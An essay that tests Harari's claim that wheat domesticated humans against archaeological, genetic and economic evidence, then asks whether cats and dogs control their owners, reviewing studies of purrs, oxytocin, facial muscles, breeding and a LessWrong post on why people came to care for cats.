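The economist Samuel Bowles tested the claim about labour in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (2011) by estimating how much food an hour of work produced. He used records of recent foragers and of farmers who worked with hand tools. For farming, he counted the hours spent growing and processing the crop, including the hours spent growing grain that was later lost in storage or kept for seed. Cereal farming returned an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour, against 1,662 for foraging. A family that needed 10,000 kilocalories a day would have had to farm for 9.6 hours or forage for 6.0.

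Bowles then allowed for risk and delay. A farmer who depends on two crops can lose most of a year's food to bad weather, while a forager can turn to many other species. Farmers also wait months for the return on their work. These adjustments lowered the ratio of farming to foraging from 0.63 to 0.58 or 0.59.

These figures are rough. Recent foragers and farmers differ from those of 10,000 years ago, and foraging returns varied so widely that the unadjusted difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance in one of Bowles's two statistical tests. But most known biases favour farming. For example, the farmers in his data had metal tools and improved crops. Only 46 per cent of a wild einkorn harvest was edible by weight, compared with 76 per cent for modern einkorn.

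Bowles argues that people had a reason to start farming because they could gain by farming a little, even if farming was worse than foraging on average. For example, a forager who works five hours a day and collects the easiest food first might get 2,400, 2,000, 1,600, 1,200 and 800 kilocalories in successive hours, an average of 1,600. If an hour of cultivation brings in 1,041, she gains 241 by farming instead of foraging in the last hour, but would lose 159 by also farming in the fourth. Farming for all five hours would give her 5,205 kilocalories instead of 8,000.

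This makes part-time farming easier to explain than full-time farming, because a family gives up its most productive foraging last. It also limits Harari's second premise. Full-time cereal farmers probably worked harder for their food than foragers, but the first people to sow wheat may have made their lives slightly easier. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), add that some early farmers could sow on mud left by seasonal floods, where they needed to do little digging or clearing.

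Other people also imposed some of the labour that Harari attributes to wheat. In ancient Mesopotamia, officials forced men to dig and repair canals, work that Markley counts among humanity's services to the grasses. The tax collectors Scott describes took part of what farmers grew, so farmers had to grow more than they needed. The canals did help the wheat, but if a man digs because an official will punish him for leaving, the official controls him, rather than the wheat.

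### Whether farmers were less healthy

Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood, so archaeologists use it as a rough measure of health. Since the 1980s, many studies have found that people became shorter after taking up farming, although *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* notes that in some places height stayed the same or rose slightly. It attributes the declines to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and infections that spread more easily in settled communities.

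Genes also affect height, which seriously complicates the picture in Europe, where farming arrived largely with migrants from what is now Turkey. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimated height from ancient DNA and found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height dropped sharply when farmers arrived. Shorter skeletons could therefore come from a genetically shorter population that was no less healthy.

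In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate genetic from non-genetic causes of differences in height. They used bones and DNA from 167 people who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. From the DNA, they calculated a score for each person's inherited tendency to be tall, then compared the person's height with that of others with similar scores. After accounting for these scores, Neolithic people, who lived in the first farming period, were 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them (p = 0.040). Later people gradually regained the height.

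However, the score accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the difference fell to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). The sample also included only 23 hunter-gatherers. The result therefore gives Harari's view some support but is not conclusive.

Larger collections of skeletons help date the changes in growth and body size around the start of farming. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming in Central/Southeast Europe* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) uses 407 skeletons to describe impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics across the transition to farming in the central Mediterranean* reports that body size changed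 over millennia both before and after the transition, so farming cannot have caused the earlier changes.

Many early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers, but the extent and causes of the difference varied from place to place. Harari would also need evidence other than height to support his claims about slipped discs and hernias.

### Settlement

People seem to have settled before they farmed wheat, at least in the Levant (the lands along the eastern Mediterranean), contrary to Harari's claim that wheat fields forced them to settle. Some of the Natufians, who lived there before farming began, built stone houses, lived in them for much of the year and gathered wild cereals. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* describes this harvesting at one site, where people cut some of the stems with sickles but probably collected most of the grain in other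 ways.

Wild cereals may have made it easier to stay in one place, because people could store the grain. In Markley's account, too, people settled first, during a period of plenty, and became dependent on grasses afterwards. Once they had fields, they had more reason to stay. But if people settled before they began cultivating crops, the work of cultivation didn't cause them to settle.

### More people with worse lives

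If farming was harder and less healthy than foraging, its spread needs an explanation. Bowles suggests that some groups took up farming where local conditions favoured it and then outgrew their neighbours. Foragers have to carry their small children when they move camp, whereas farmers can stay put and raise more of them. Larger populations could also take land from smaller ones.

The difference in growth could have been small. If the number of foragers stayed constant while the number of farmers grew by 0.1 per cent a year, the farming population would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 years and 20 times after 3,000. This could happen even if each farmer was shorter, hungrier and more tired than a forager throughout.

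Wheat and people have a mutualistic relationship by the biological definition, since both became more numerous. Harari's argument is about welfare, and he acknowledges that the extra food went into "population explosions and pampered elites". He can reasonably call this bad for the average farmer, but that doesn't make wheat a parasite.

Population growth also explains how people could become trapped in farming. In *Sapiens*, Harari describes small improvements that each seemed sensible and fed a few more children, until there were too many people to go back to foraging. *Spread of the cycles* gives a similar account. When few people share a landscape, foraging yields more than farming for the same work. As their numbers rise, each extra hour of foraging brings in less, while an extra hour of farming brings in about the same as before, as long as there is spare land. Above a certain density,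 some farming becomes worthwhile, and if the population falls again, people can return to foraging.

This trap depends on the ratio of people to land, so a population that had grown just as much on barley or rice would be in the same position. Wheat helped make such growth possible, but the account doesn't require wheat to have manipulated anyone.

### The slow change in wheat

When wild wheat ripens, its ears shatter, or break apart, and the grains fall to the ground, where they can germinate. In a rare mutant, the ear stays whole. This mutation is nearly fatal in the wild because the seeds stay on the dead plant, but it helps farmers, who lose less grain during the harvest.

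Cutting or uprooting ripe wheat favours non-shattering mutants, which keep their grains attached, because many of the wild type's grains fall off before the harvester gets them home. If people sow some of what they gather, the next crop will contain more mutants. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies (1990) estimated from experiments with wild wheat that non-shattering plants could take over within 20 to 200 years, but archaeological finds suggest that it took about 2,000 to 4,000 years.

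A simple model shows how different these histories are. Wheat mostly fertilises itself, so the ratio of mutants to wild-type plants after t harvests is roughly

R₀ × (1 + s)ᵗ

where R₀ is the ratio at the start and s is the mutant's advantage in each harvest. Suppose that one plant in a million is a mutant at first, and that the change is complete when 99 in 100 are.

| Time taken | Advantage needed in each harvest |
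|---|---|
| 20 years | 151 per cent |
| 200 years | 9.6 per cent |
| 2,000 years | 0.92 per cent |
| 4,000 years | 0.46 per cent |

The real advantage of ears that stay whole must have varied from year to year, and people may often have added wild seed to their fields. But on average, selection for such ears was far weaker than it could have been.

Graeber and Wengrow argue that wheat was domesticated too slowly to fit Harari's account. If wheat had quickly drawn people into a life of toil, cultivation should have changed the plant within a few generations. Instead, people seem to have grown cereals for about 3,000 years while also hunting, gathering and herding, without committing to any one crop. They compare Harari's account to the Garden of Eden story, with wheat in place of the serpent.

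Their objection works well against a sudden trap but less well against a gradual one. Slow change in the ears is also weak evidence of how hard people worked. Someone who beats ripe ears over a basket collects the grains that fall most easily, which does not favour the mutant however long she works. Harvesting the grain while it is still green has a similar effect. Archaeologists still dispute when cultivation began. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation in relation to emerging cereal cultivation* describes the argument that people farmed wild cereals before the plants showed clear signs of domestication. The argument rests partly on larger grains and on the seeds of plants that look like field weeds.

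*The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering to Plant Domestication* interprets the same slow transition differently, as a series of steps that each gave people slightly more control over their supply of plant food. This account is also partly conjecture, since it relies on what recent foragers do, but it fits the centuries of mixed foraging and farming at least as well as the idea of a trap.

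### Genetic changes in wheat and people

Losing the ability to shatter made wheat dependent on people. An ear that stays whole needs someone to thresh it and sow the grains, so an unharvested field of modern wheat may sprout for a year or two but will rarely last. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) defines domestic populations by this kind of dependence.

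People also changed genetically, though much less drastically. Saliva contains amylase, an enzyme that starts to break down starch, and some people have more copies of the gene for it than others. Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues (2024) examined 533 ancient genomes and found that extra copies of the gene had become much more common in Europe and western Asia over the past 12,000 years. This suggests that selection favoured them as people ate more starch. Yılmaz, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) traced the first duplications back perhaps 800,000 years. Hunter-gatherers therefore already had extra copies, and farming made them more common.

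Extra copies of the amylase gene in humans are evidence of coevolution, but weak evidence that wheat domesticated us. Amylase also acts on the starch in barley, rice and potatoes. Many adults can digest milk because a genetic change spread after people began to keep dairy animals, yet few would say that cows domesticated humans. A person with few copies of the amylase gene can still live on something other than wheat, while a wheat plant that cannot scatter its seeds has no comparable alternative.

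### Competitive wheat and its reversal

Early fields also made wheat more competitive, with no obvious benefit to farmers. *Evolution of competitiveness during wheat domestication* (Shan, Gómez-Fernández and Evers, 2026) compared wild wheats with landraces, or traditional farm varieties, from three separate domestications and found that the landraces competed more strongly in each case. In computer simulations of plant growth, the advantage came from larger, more upright leaves and a main shoot that kept growing at the expense of side shoots. These traits let a plant grow above its neighbours and shade them.

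Competitive plants can spread without anyone choosing them. Suppose a farmer has equal numbers of two types, one restrained and one competitive. If each type grew in a separate field, a restrained plant would produce 100 grains and a competitive one would produce 80, because competitive plants waste energy shading each other. In a mixed field, the competitive plants take light from the restrained ones and produce 105 grains each, while the restrained ones produce 75. If the farmer sows a random part of the harvest, 58 per cent of next year's plants will be competitive. If their relative advantage stays the same, their share will be about 97 per cent after ten sowings, and the farmer will be getting less grain than at the start, despite wanting more.

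Shan and colleagues next compared wild durum wheat with landraces and elite modern varieties. They found that competitiveness rose early in domestication and that modern breeding reversed the increase, mostly through smaller leaves and shorter stem segments. Colin Osborne, one of the study's leaders, says in the University of Sheffield's *Early farming unintentionally bred highly competitive "warrior" wheat, study finds* that high yields in crowded fields need plants that "cooperate not compete", so breeders had to undo the competitiveness that had evolved. *Unravelling the impact of domestication on competitive ability in durum wheat*, a separate experiment on 39 types of durum, also found that the wild plants were not the better competitors.

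They could do this because they changed how they selected plants. A breeder who grows each type in its own plot will see the restrained plants produce 100 grains and the competitive ones 80, and can keep seed from the better plot. Traditional farmers had the same two types but never saw that comparison.

The best-known reversal came with the Green Revolution, the rapid rise in crop yields from the 1950s and 1960s onwards. Tall wheat with a heavy ear tends to fall over, and farmers can lose 25 to 50 per cent of the grain as a result, according to *A Gain‐of‐Function Mutation in DELLA Selectively Alters Protein Interactions to Regulate Wheat*. Fertiliser makes this worse by producing heavier ears. Breeders such as Norman Borlaug, working in Mexico, introduced gene variants that shorten the stem. Normally a growth hormone, gibberellin, makes the plant break down proteins that hold back its growth.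 The variants make those proteins resistant to breakdown, so the stem stays short whatever the hormone level.

In *How close have historical domestication and modern breeding come to ideotypes for yield*, Shan, Evers and colleagues (2026) simulated wheat at 16 plants per square metre, to represent early fields, and at 400, to represent modern ones. They concluded that modern varieties divide their growth between ears, stems and leaves in nearly the best way for dense planting, but that breeders could still improve the angle of the leaves and the spacing along the stem. The simulation included only combinations of traits that existing wheats show, so it may have missed better ones.

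Breeders' ability to reverse wheat's evolution is the clearest evidence that humans, rather than wheat, can set the direction of change. Wheat had been evolving taller stems, which helped individual plants compete for light, but breeders selected for shorter ones and got them within decades. Nothing suggests that wheat could similarly respond to farmers' behavior by evolving to make them work less or live somewhere else.

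The Biologist's *Nature's Greatest Success*, a review of Spengler's book, reports that domestication became more deliberate only in the last two centuries. For most of the previous ten thousand years, farmers controlled where wheat grew and when they cut it, but had little control over how it evolved. Selection caused most of the changes in wheat, and neither species intended the result.

### Definitions of domestication

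Whether wheat domesticated people also depends on the definition of domestication, which biologists and archaeologists do not agree on. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder defined it in 2015 as a mutualism lasting many generations, in which one organism takes on significant influence over the reproduction and care of another to get a more predictable supply of something it needs. The other organism gains an advantage over members of its own species outside the relationship.

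Parts of Zeder's definition fit wheat as the domesticator. The relation has lasted, both species have grown in number, and wheat gets a predictable supply of sowing and weeding. Farming populations also outgrew foraging ones. The requirement of influence over "reproduction and care" is harder to meet. Having grain to eat may have allowed farmers to have more children, but wheat does not select which farmers have them, protect the children or keep other species away from them. Farmers do all these things for wheat. Wheat meets the definition only if "influence over reproduction and care" includes the effect of any food on which people thrive.

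In *What is domestication?*, Purugganan (2022) describes domestication more strictly, as a specialised mutualism in which one species "controls the fitness of another" to gain resources or services, and he questions the idea that humans are domesticated. A farmer can decide which wheat will supply next year's seed and which will become bread. Wheat also affects people's fitness, sometimes severely when a harvest fails, but it cannot favour one group of people over another according to how they treat it.

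Purugganan's definition allows non-human domesticators such as insects, so wheat's lack of a brain or intentions does not by itself rule it out. Leafcutter ants grow a fungus for food, remove competing moulds, and carry a piece of the fungus with them when a young queen founds a new nest. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* proposes that some damselfish have domesticated tiny shrimps. The fish tend patches of algae on coral reefs and shelter swarms of the shrimps from predators, and the shrimps' waste fertilises the algae. A fairly simple animal can therefore domesticate another species if it manages that species' life, but wheat does not qualify because it does not manage human lives.

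Lord and colleagues define domestication as the evolution of a non-human population in response to a human-made environment. This definition rules out wheat having domesticated humans, whatever the evidence, so it offers no independent reason to reject Harari's claim. The better reason is that wheat and humans do different things for each other, a difference that Zeder's and Purugganan's definitions both highlight.

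### The five questions

The table applies the five-question test in both directions, because people and wheat each steer the other.

| Question | Wheat steering people | People steering wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a target? | At most, getting people to sow it again | A good harvest and, more recently, chosen traits such as short stems |
| How wide is the range? | Very wide, including work, diet and where people live | Wide, including where wheat grows, which plants reproduce and what they look like |
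| Is there correction? | None shown | Yes, by weeding, resowing and breeding |
| Does it hold against resistance? | Only while people lack other food | Mostly, though evolution can work against the farmer |
| Can the steered party end it? | Yes, although large populations can do so only slowly | Hardly ever |

It is doubtful that wheat evolved to appeal to people. The starch in a grain evolved to feed the seedling, and people who ate the grain destroyed the plant's offspring. Shan and colleagues report that both theory and experiments point to an unintended cause for larger grains, possibly competition between plants. If so, larger grains, one of wheat's main attractions, did not evolve because people liked them.

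The claim that wheat controls humans fails because wheat has no way to correct a farmer who stops tending it. A farmer who stops weeding will get a smaller harvest, and hunger may send him back to the field, much as the burning blister of the Guinea worm goes on hurting until the person does something about it. But the harvest shrinks because weeds take the light and water, and if the farmer satisfies his hunger with lentils or mutton instead, the wheat cannot respond.

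People have left cereal farming. Stevens and Fuller (2012) argued that farmers who brought cereals to Britain largely gave them up after several centuries, and relied on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts for well over a thousand years. Other archaeologists think that gaps in the evidence exaggerate the change. Elsewhere, people could leave farming to herd animals, which ate grass that nobody had to plant. Markley quotes an ancient comparison of the Xiongnu, herders of the Asian steppe, with the Chinese, who wore themselves out building houses and ploughing.

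The world's population of more than eight billion could not live by foraging, and wheat supplies about 20 per cent of its calories. Replacing wheat with rice, maize and potatoes would take many years, and losing the crop suddenly would cause famine. This heavy dependence limits what people can safely do, but they can still choose which wheat to grow, how much to grow, and what to breed next.

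## Pets and the human response to them

People keep pets mainly for company, and most pets do no work. Americans nevertheless spend about $150 billion a year on them, according to the American Pet Products Association. Cats and dogs want things, such as food and attention, so they could control a person even on a literal reading of Dennett's definition. Unlike wheat, which cannot respond when a farmer neglects it, a hungry cat can wake its owner.

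### The cry in the purr

Karen McComb, who studies animal communication at the University of Sussex, had a cat called Pepo that woke her in the mornings with an insistent purr. To find out why it was so hard to ignore, McComb, Taylor and colleagues compared the purrs of cats that were seeking food with those of cats that were not (*The cry embedded within the purr*, 2009). Many cats stop purring around strangers, so McComb had to teach owners to make the recordings (National Geographic, *Cats manipulate their owners with a cry embedded in a purr*).

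The researchers recorded ten cats and played the purrs at equal volume to 50 people. Listeners rated the food-seeking purrs as more urgent and less pleasant than ordinary ones. People who had never owned a cat could also hear the difference, though owners were slightly better at it. Ordinary purrs are low-pitched, but the food-seeking ones also contained a sound at around 380 hertz, similar in pitch to a baby's cry. The louder this sound was within the purr, the more urgent the purr seemed. When the researchers removed it from the recordings, listeners found the purrs less urgent but no more pleasant (Why Evolution Is True, *A cat's "solicitation purr" contains a cry*, 2015).

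The listeners only judged sounds, so the experiment doesn't show that the cry gets a cat fed sooner. It also doesn't show how common the cry is. McComb began with her own cat and others like it, and several owners who commented on the 2015 post had never heard their cats make the cry.

Cats may have evolved the cry in their purrs, or each cat may learn it. McComb suggested that ordinary purrs contain a faint version, which cats learn to exaggerate when it works. If so, an owner who gets up to fill the bowl is also training the cat to purr that way. Raising kittens by hand, away from their mothers, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

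### Gazing and oxytocin

Dogs may obtain care partly by looking at people. *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (Nagasawa, Mitsui and colleagues, 2015) linked a dog's gaze to oxytocin, a hormone that helps mothers bond with their infants. Thirty owners spent half an hour with their dogs and gave urine samples before and after. Oxytocin rose most in the owners whose dogs gazed at them longest, and it rose in those dogs too. Eleven hand-reared wolves rarely made eye contact with their owners, and oxytocin did not rise in the wolves or the owners.

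In a second experiment, Nagasawa and colleagues gave 27 dogs oxytocin through the nose. The female dogs then gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose, although only the dogs had been given any. The researchers proposed a loop in which a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, the owner becomes more affectionate, and the affection raises the dog's oxytocin. They thought the loop had evolved during domestication.

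In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data and found that the owner's sex seemed to matter more than the animal's species. Oxytocin rose in women who owned dogs or wolves, but not in men. Women made up 82 per cent of the dog owners but only 55 per cent of the wolf owners. The sample of 11 wolves was also too small. Even if gazing had affected wolf owners as strongly as dog owners, 71 per cent of samples that size would have failed to show it. They calculated that a reliable comparison needed 44 wolves and 44 dogs.

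In *Oxytocin-Gaze Positive Loop and the Coevolution of Human-Dog Bonds*, Fiset and Plourde (2015) objected that at least one member of the research team had taken part in the study with his own two dogs. Participants were not supposed to know its purpose, and someone who did might have looked at his dogs for longer.

Later studies have mostly found little or no sign of the hormonal effect. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, asked 20 women to cuddle their own dog, another dog they knew and a toy dog, for 15 minutes each on different days. Overall, oxytocin did not rise in the women or the dogs, though individuals varied widely. *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions* (2019), a trial with 26 dogs, also found no substantial change in the dogs' oxytocin after a walk or friendly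 contact.

One of the main weaknesses of the 2015 comparison was that the dogs were pets and the wolves were not. Wirobski, Range and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release* by testing ten wolves and 11 dogs, all hand-raised in the same way and living in packs. Petting did not raise oxytocin in either group, and the women who petted the animals showed no change either. In ten pet dogs, however, oxytocin was higher after more physical contact with the owner. This suggests that living as a pet matters more than domestication for dogs' oxytocin response.

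Studies that gave dogs oxytocin have also had mixed results. *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner* (2017), from Nagasawa's group, found that it increased gazing in Japanese breeds. But *Nasally-Administered Oxytocin Has Limited Effects on Owner-Directed Attachment Behavior in Pet Dogs*, a double-blind study of 40 dogs, found little effect on how they behaved towards their owners.

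A 2026 review, *Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief*, still presents the oxytocin loop as demonstrated. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that contact sometimes raises oxytocin in some dogs and owners. Even a well-established loop would be evidence of influence rather than control, because a rise in the hormone is a poor guide to what an owner will do next.

### Raised eyebrows

Dogs can raise the inner ends of their eyebrows, which makes their eyes look larger and more like a baby's. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues dissected the heads of six dogs and four grey wolves for *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs* (2019). The faces differed only around the eyes. The dogs routinely had a muscle that raises the inner brow, while the wolves usually had only a few scattered fibres in its place. The team also filmed 27 dogs and nine wolves with people, and the dogs raised their brows more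 often and more strongly. The researchers suggested that people had preferred dogs that made this expression, so the muscle spread during domestication.

Other wild relatives of the dog make this explanation less likely. *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too* (2024) reports a well-developed version of the muscle in coyotes, which people never domesticated. *Beyond Domestication* (De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports the muscle in all 12 animals dissected, from four South American species. The common ancestor of these animals may have had the muscle, and grey wolves may have lost most of it. Dogs would then have kept an old trait that people happen to like.

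Bridget Waller and colleagues (2013) had already tested whether the expression helps dogs in shelters. They filmed 27 dogs, all Staffordshire bull terriers or mastiffs, for two minutes each and recorded how long each dog waited for a home. They estimated that a dog would wait about 50 days if it raised its brows five times, 35 days if it did so ten times, and 28 days if it did so 15 times. No other facial movement they measured predicted adoption in this way.

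The sample was small, and the people who adopted the dogs had not seen the films. Dogs that often raise their brows may also be friendlier in ways that visitors notice. Even if the expression gets dogs adopted, it may not help them reproduce, because many shelters neuter dogs before or soon after adoption.

Dogs seem to respond to whether anyone is watching. Kaminski and colleagues (2017) filmed 24 dogs and found that they moved their faces more when a person was facing them than when she had her back turned. Showing them food made no difference, so there is no sign that dogs deliberately use these expressions to ask for food.

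### Pets as social parasites

The psychologist John Archer argued in *Why Do People Love Their Pets?* (1997) that pets are social parasites, animals that live by exploiting another species' social behaviour. He wanted to explain why many people spend a good deal of time and food on an unrelated animal when natural selection should favour people who spend them on children and other relatives. He proposed that pets trigger responses that evolved for human relationships, chiefly those between parents and children.

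Archer thought this happened in two stages. First, a large head, big eyes and a small nose attract people to an animal because babies have these features too. Then people come to believe that the animal understands and loves them, which keeps them attached. A pet never criticises its owner, so some people find the relationship more satisfying than their relationships with other people.

He compared pets with cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, partly because the chick's rapid calls sound like a whole brood of warblers. The food-seeking purr might work similarly. Brain imaging provides some support for the parental part of the argument. *Mechanisms of Social Attachment Between Children and Pet Dogs*, a 2024 review, describes research in which pictures of a mother's own child and of the family dog activated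 many of the same areas of her brain.

Even if pets reduce fitness, selection may not favour people who don't respond to them, because such people might also respond less to babies. Suppose that ignoring infant-like signals raised a woman's fitness by 1 per cent, by saving resources she would have spent on pets, but lowered it by 3 per cent because she missed some of her own children's needs. Her fitness would fall by about 2 per cent overall, so the trait would not spread.

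The comparison with cuckoos has limits. A young cuckoo pushes the warbler's eggs out of the nest, so its host usually loses the whole brood. Most pet owners raise their children as well as they would have without a pet, and they choose the animal, often after comparing several. A parasite must leave its host worse off, so Archer's label fits only if keeping pets harms owners.

### Whether owners gain

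Pet owners often appear healthier than other people. Erika Friedmann and colleagues (1980) followed 92 patients after they left a hospital's heart unit. Within a year, three of the 53 pet owners had died, compared with 11 of the 39 others. Caroline Kramer and colleagues (2019) combined ten studies covering about 3.8 million people and found that dog owners had a 24 per cent lower risk of death.

But healthy people are also more likely to get a dog, because they can walk it, and many of the studies in that analysis did not adjust for such differences. Jeremy Miles and colleagues (2017) compared children in more than 5,000 Californian households and found that those with a cat or dog were healthier on several measures. The differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for income, housing and similar factors.

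Experiments avoid this problem, but it is hard to persuade people to let chance decide whether they get a pet. Karen Allen and colleagues (2001) did so with 48 stockbrokers who lived alone, had high blood pressure and were willing to have an animal. All of them took a drug to lower their blood pressure, and half also got a cat or dog. Six months later, stressful tasks raised blood pressure less in the pet owners. This is good evidence that pets can benefit people like these stockbrokers, but not that they benefit a family that finds its dog a burden.

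Pets also harm people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2009 that cats and dogs caused about 86,000 injuries a year in the United States by making people fall. Dogs bite people, and owners grieve when their animals die.

None of these studies measured whether owners leave more or fewer descendants, which is what Archer's argument is about. Many owners are probably better off with pets, even if they lose a little reproductive fitness. The claim that pets are parasites in the biological sense is still a hypothesis, and the companionship they provide is a reason to doubt it.

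### What owners decide

Owners, and the breeders who supply them, decide which animals reproduce. Danika Bannasch and colleagues (2021) examined DNA from 227 dog breeds and found that the average dog was about as inbred as the offspring of a brother and sister. Breeders have also selected for features that harm the animals. The folded ears of the Scottish Fold cat come from a mutation that damages cartilage throughout the body and can cause painful arthritis. Pugs and bulldogs have such short faces that many struggle to breathe. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams (2010) found that more than 80 per cent of bulldog litters in a British survey needed a caesarean. Kirsten McMillan and colleagues (2024) found a median lifespan of 9.8 years for French bulldogs in Britain, compared with 12.5 for dogs as a whole.

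These breeds are popular partly because their flat faces and large eyes look like a baby's. These features attract care, so breeders have exaggerated them, which has harmed the animals. Breeding may also have made dogs' emotions harder to identify from their faces. *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions* (2024) reports that wolves' emotional states were easier to identify from their facial movements than dogs' were. The unusual heads of some breeds may be part of the reason.

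Most owners don't let their pets breed. Karyen Chu and colleagues (2009) estimated that 80 per cent of pet cats in the United States were neutered. The biologist John Bradshaw has argued that this could make cats less friendly, because the next generation comes disproportionately from strays that avoid people. Suppose a stray population produces 100 friendly kittens and 100 wary ones. If people take in and neuter 60 of the friendly kittens and 20 of the wary ones, 40 friendly cats and 80 wary ones are left to breed. If kittens take after their parents, only about a third of the next generation will be friendly. Being good at getting care would then leave a cat with fewer offspring, even though it improved the cat's life.

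Owners use leads, fences and closed doors to control where their pets go. Many American cats never go outside. Owners also choose what their pets eat, although begging affects how much. Vets in a 2022 survey by the Association for Pet Obesity Prevention classed 59 per cent of the dogs and 61 per cent of the cats as overweight or obese. A pet that gets more food by begging may therefore shorten its life without being able to know it.

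People also decide when many pets die. An owner may ask a vet to put down an animal in pain, or give up a healthy one to a shelter. According to Shelter Animals Count, which collects records from American shelters, about 5.8 million cats and dogs entered shelters and rescue organisations in 2024. Families adopted about 4.2 million, and shelters killed about 607,000, roughly one for every ten that came in. In the early 1970s, by most estimates, shelters killed more than ten million a year. The decline came largely from neutering and adoption campaigns.

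### Cats and dogs without owners

The world probably has at least 700 million dogs, and perhaps three-quarters of them roam freely, choose their own mates and live largely on scraps and waste. They have more freedom than Western pet dogs, but much less care. Manabi Paul and colleagues (2016) followed 364 puppies born on the streets of West Bengal, India. Only 19 per cent survived to seven months, around the age when they could breed. People caused or contributed to 63 per cent of the deaths, for example by running puppies over, poisoning them or taking them away.

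In other respects, humans still decide how free-ranging dogs live, even when the dogs benefit from public concern. In August 2025, after attacks and rabies cases had led some people to demand the removal of Delhi's stray dogs, India's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to move them into shelters. Less than two weeks later, after protests by people who cared about the dogs, it ruled that most could return to the streets once neutered and vaccinated.

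People treat feral cats far more harshly than pet cats, mainly because feral cats kill native animals. In 2015 the Australian government set a target of killing two million feral cats in five years. New Zealand announced in November 2025 that it would add feral cats to the predators it aims to eradicate by 2050. People brought five cats to Marion Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, in 1949 to catch mice, and by 1977 those cats had about 3,400 descendants. South African teams introduced a cat virus, then used guns, traps and poison, and had killed all the cats by 1991.

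A feral cat is the same species as a pet cat and has the same large eyes, but its appearance does not protect it once people decide that other animals matter more.

### Where domestic cats came from

Domestic cats descend from the African wildcat, a solitary hunter. The usual account is that grain stores attracted mice, mice attracted wildcats, and farmers tolerated the cats because they were useful. A grave in Cyprus from about 7500 BC contains a person and a cat, so people had some relationship with cats by then. Until recently, many researchers thought farmers had taken domestic cats from what is now Turkey into Europe thousands of years ago. They relied largely on mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring and can mislead when different kinds of cat have interbred.

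Marco De Martino and colleagues (2025) instead compared DNA from across the genomes of 87 ancient and modern cats. The early cats from Europe and Turkey were European wildcats, some of which had interbred with African ones. Domestic cats appeared in Europe only about 2,000 years ago, and their closest wild relatives were in North Africa. The study doesn't identify exactly where or when domestication began, but given its results, domestic cats are unlikely to have spread slowly with the first farmers.

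Catching mice near people was evidently not enough to turn a wild cat into a pet. Yu Han and colleagues (2025) found that small leopard cats, a different species from the domestic cat, lived around Chinese settlements for more than 3,500 years, until about AD 150, without becoming domestic animals. The domestic cat arrived in China around AD 700, probably along the Silk Road.

### Whether people care about cats for their own sake

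The LessWrong post that cites the domestic cat makes a more hopeful argument than Archer's. It compares cats with pigs and chickens, which also became very numerous by living with people. More than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, but most live in poor conditions because people value them for meat and eggs. In contrast, people came to care about what cats themselves want. Ancient Egyptians treated cats fairly well, and people now use modern technology to give them toys and medical scans. The post's central claim is that this care improved as people became more knowledgeable and thought more carefully about morality.

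Much of the post is a joke proposal to build huge grain warehouses, fill them with mice, cats and AI systems, and wait for the AI systems to become devoted to cats. In the comments, the author says that this plan would not work and would be very unsafe, but sincerely defends several other claims. The author says that people learned what cats want and provide it sensibly, rather than keeping them permanently drugged. The author also says that past abuses came from a lack of ability, and that as people become more capable, they will treat cats better. The author thinks that evolution brought this about because it helped cats reproduce, but accepts that the sequence of events may have been extremely unlikely.

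The claim that people care for cats for their own sake is largely right. An owner who pays for an operation on an old cat that catches no mice gets nothing practical in return. But the replies to the post show that this concern has limits.

One commenter pointed out that people neuter cats. Neutering prevents unwanted kittens and makes male cats easier to live with, so it serves the owner as well as cats in general. Another commenter doubted that ancient wildcats would have approved of life in a small flat. The author agreed that the confinement was unattractive but said it was much better than what happens to cows and chickens.

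A third objection was that people in the Middle Ages burned live cats for entertainment. This is difficult to explain as a lack of ability, because the crowds knew that the cats were suffering and many found it funny. People's attitude to the suffering later changed, and greater knowledge may have encouraged that change but did not guarantee it. The treatment of feral cats also counts against a simple link between ability and kindness. An Australian device called the Felixer uses laser sensors to distinguish a passing cat from native wildlife, then sprays the cat's fur with poisonous gel, which the cat licks off. The device took considerable ingenuity to build, and its designers wanted to protect rare animals.

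People are often very fond of pugs, yet breeders have given them bodies that make it hard to breathe. One commenter said it would be horrifying to learn that aliens had done the same to humans. Cats mostly escaped this, perhaps because dogs were useful for many more jobs and people bred them into many more shapes. The same commenter also suggested that cats may just have had a lucky combination of minor traits. The Chinese leopard cats fit that suggestion, since they lived in a similar way without the same result.

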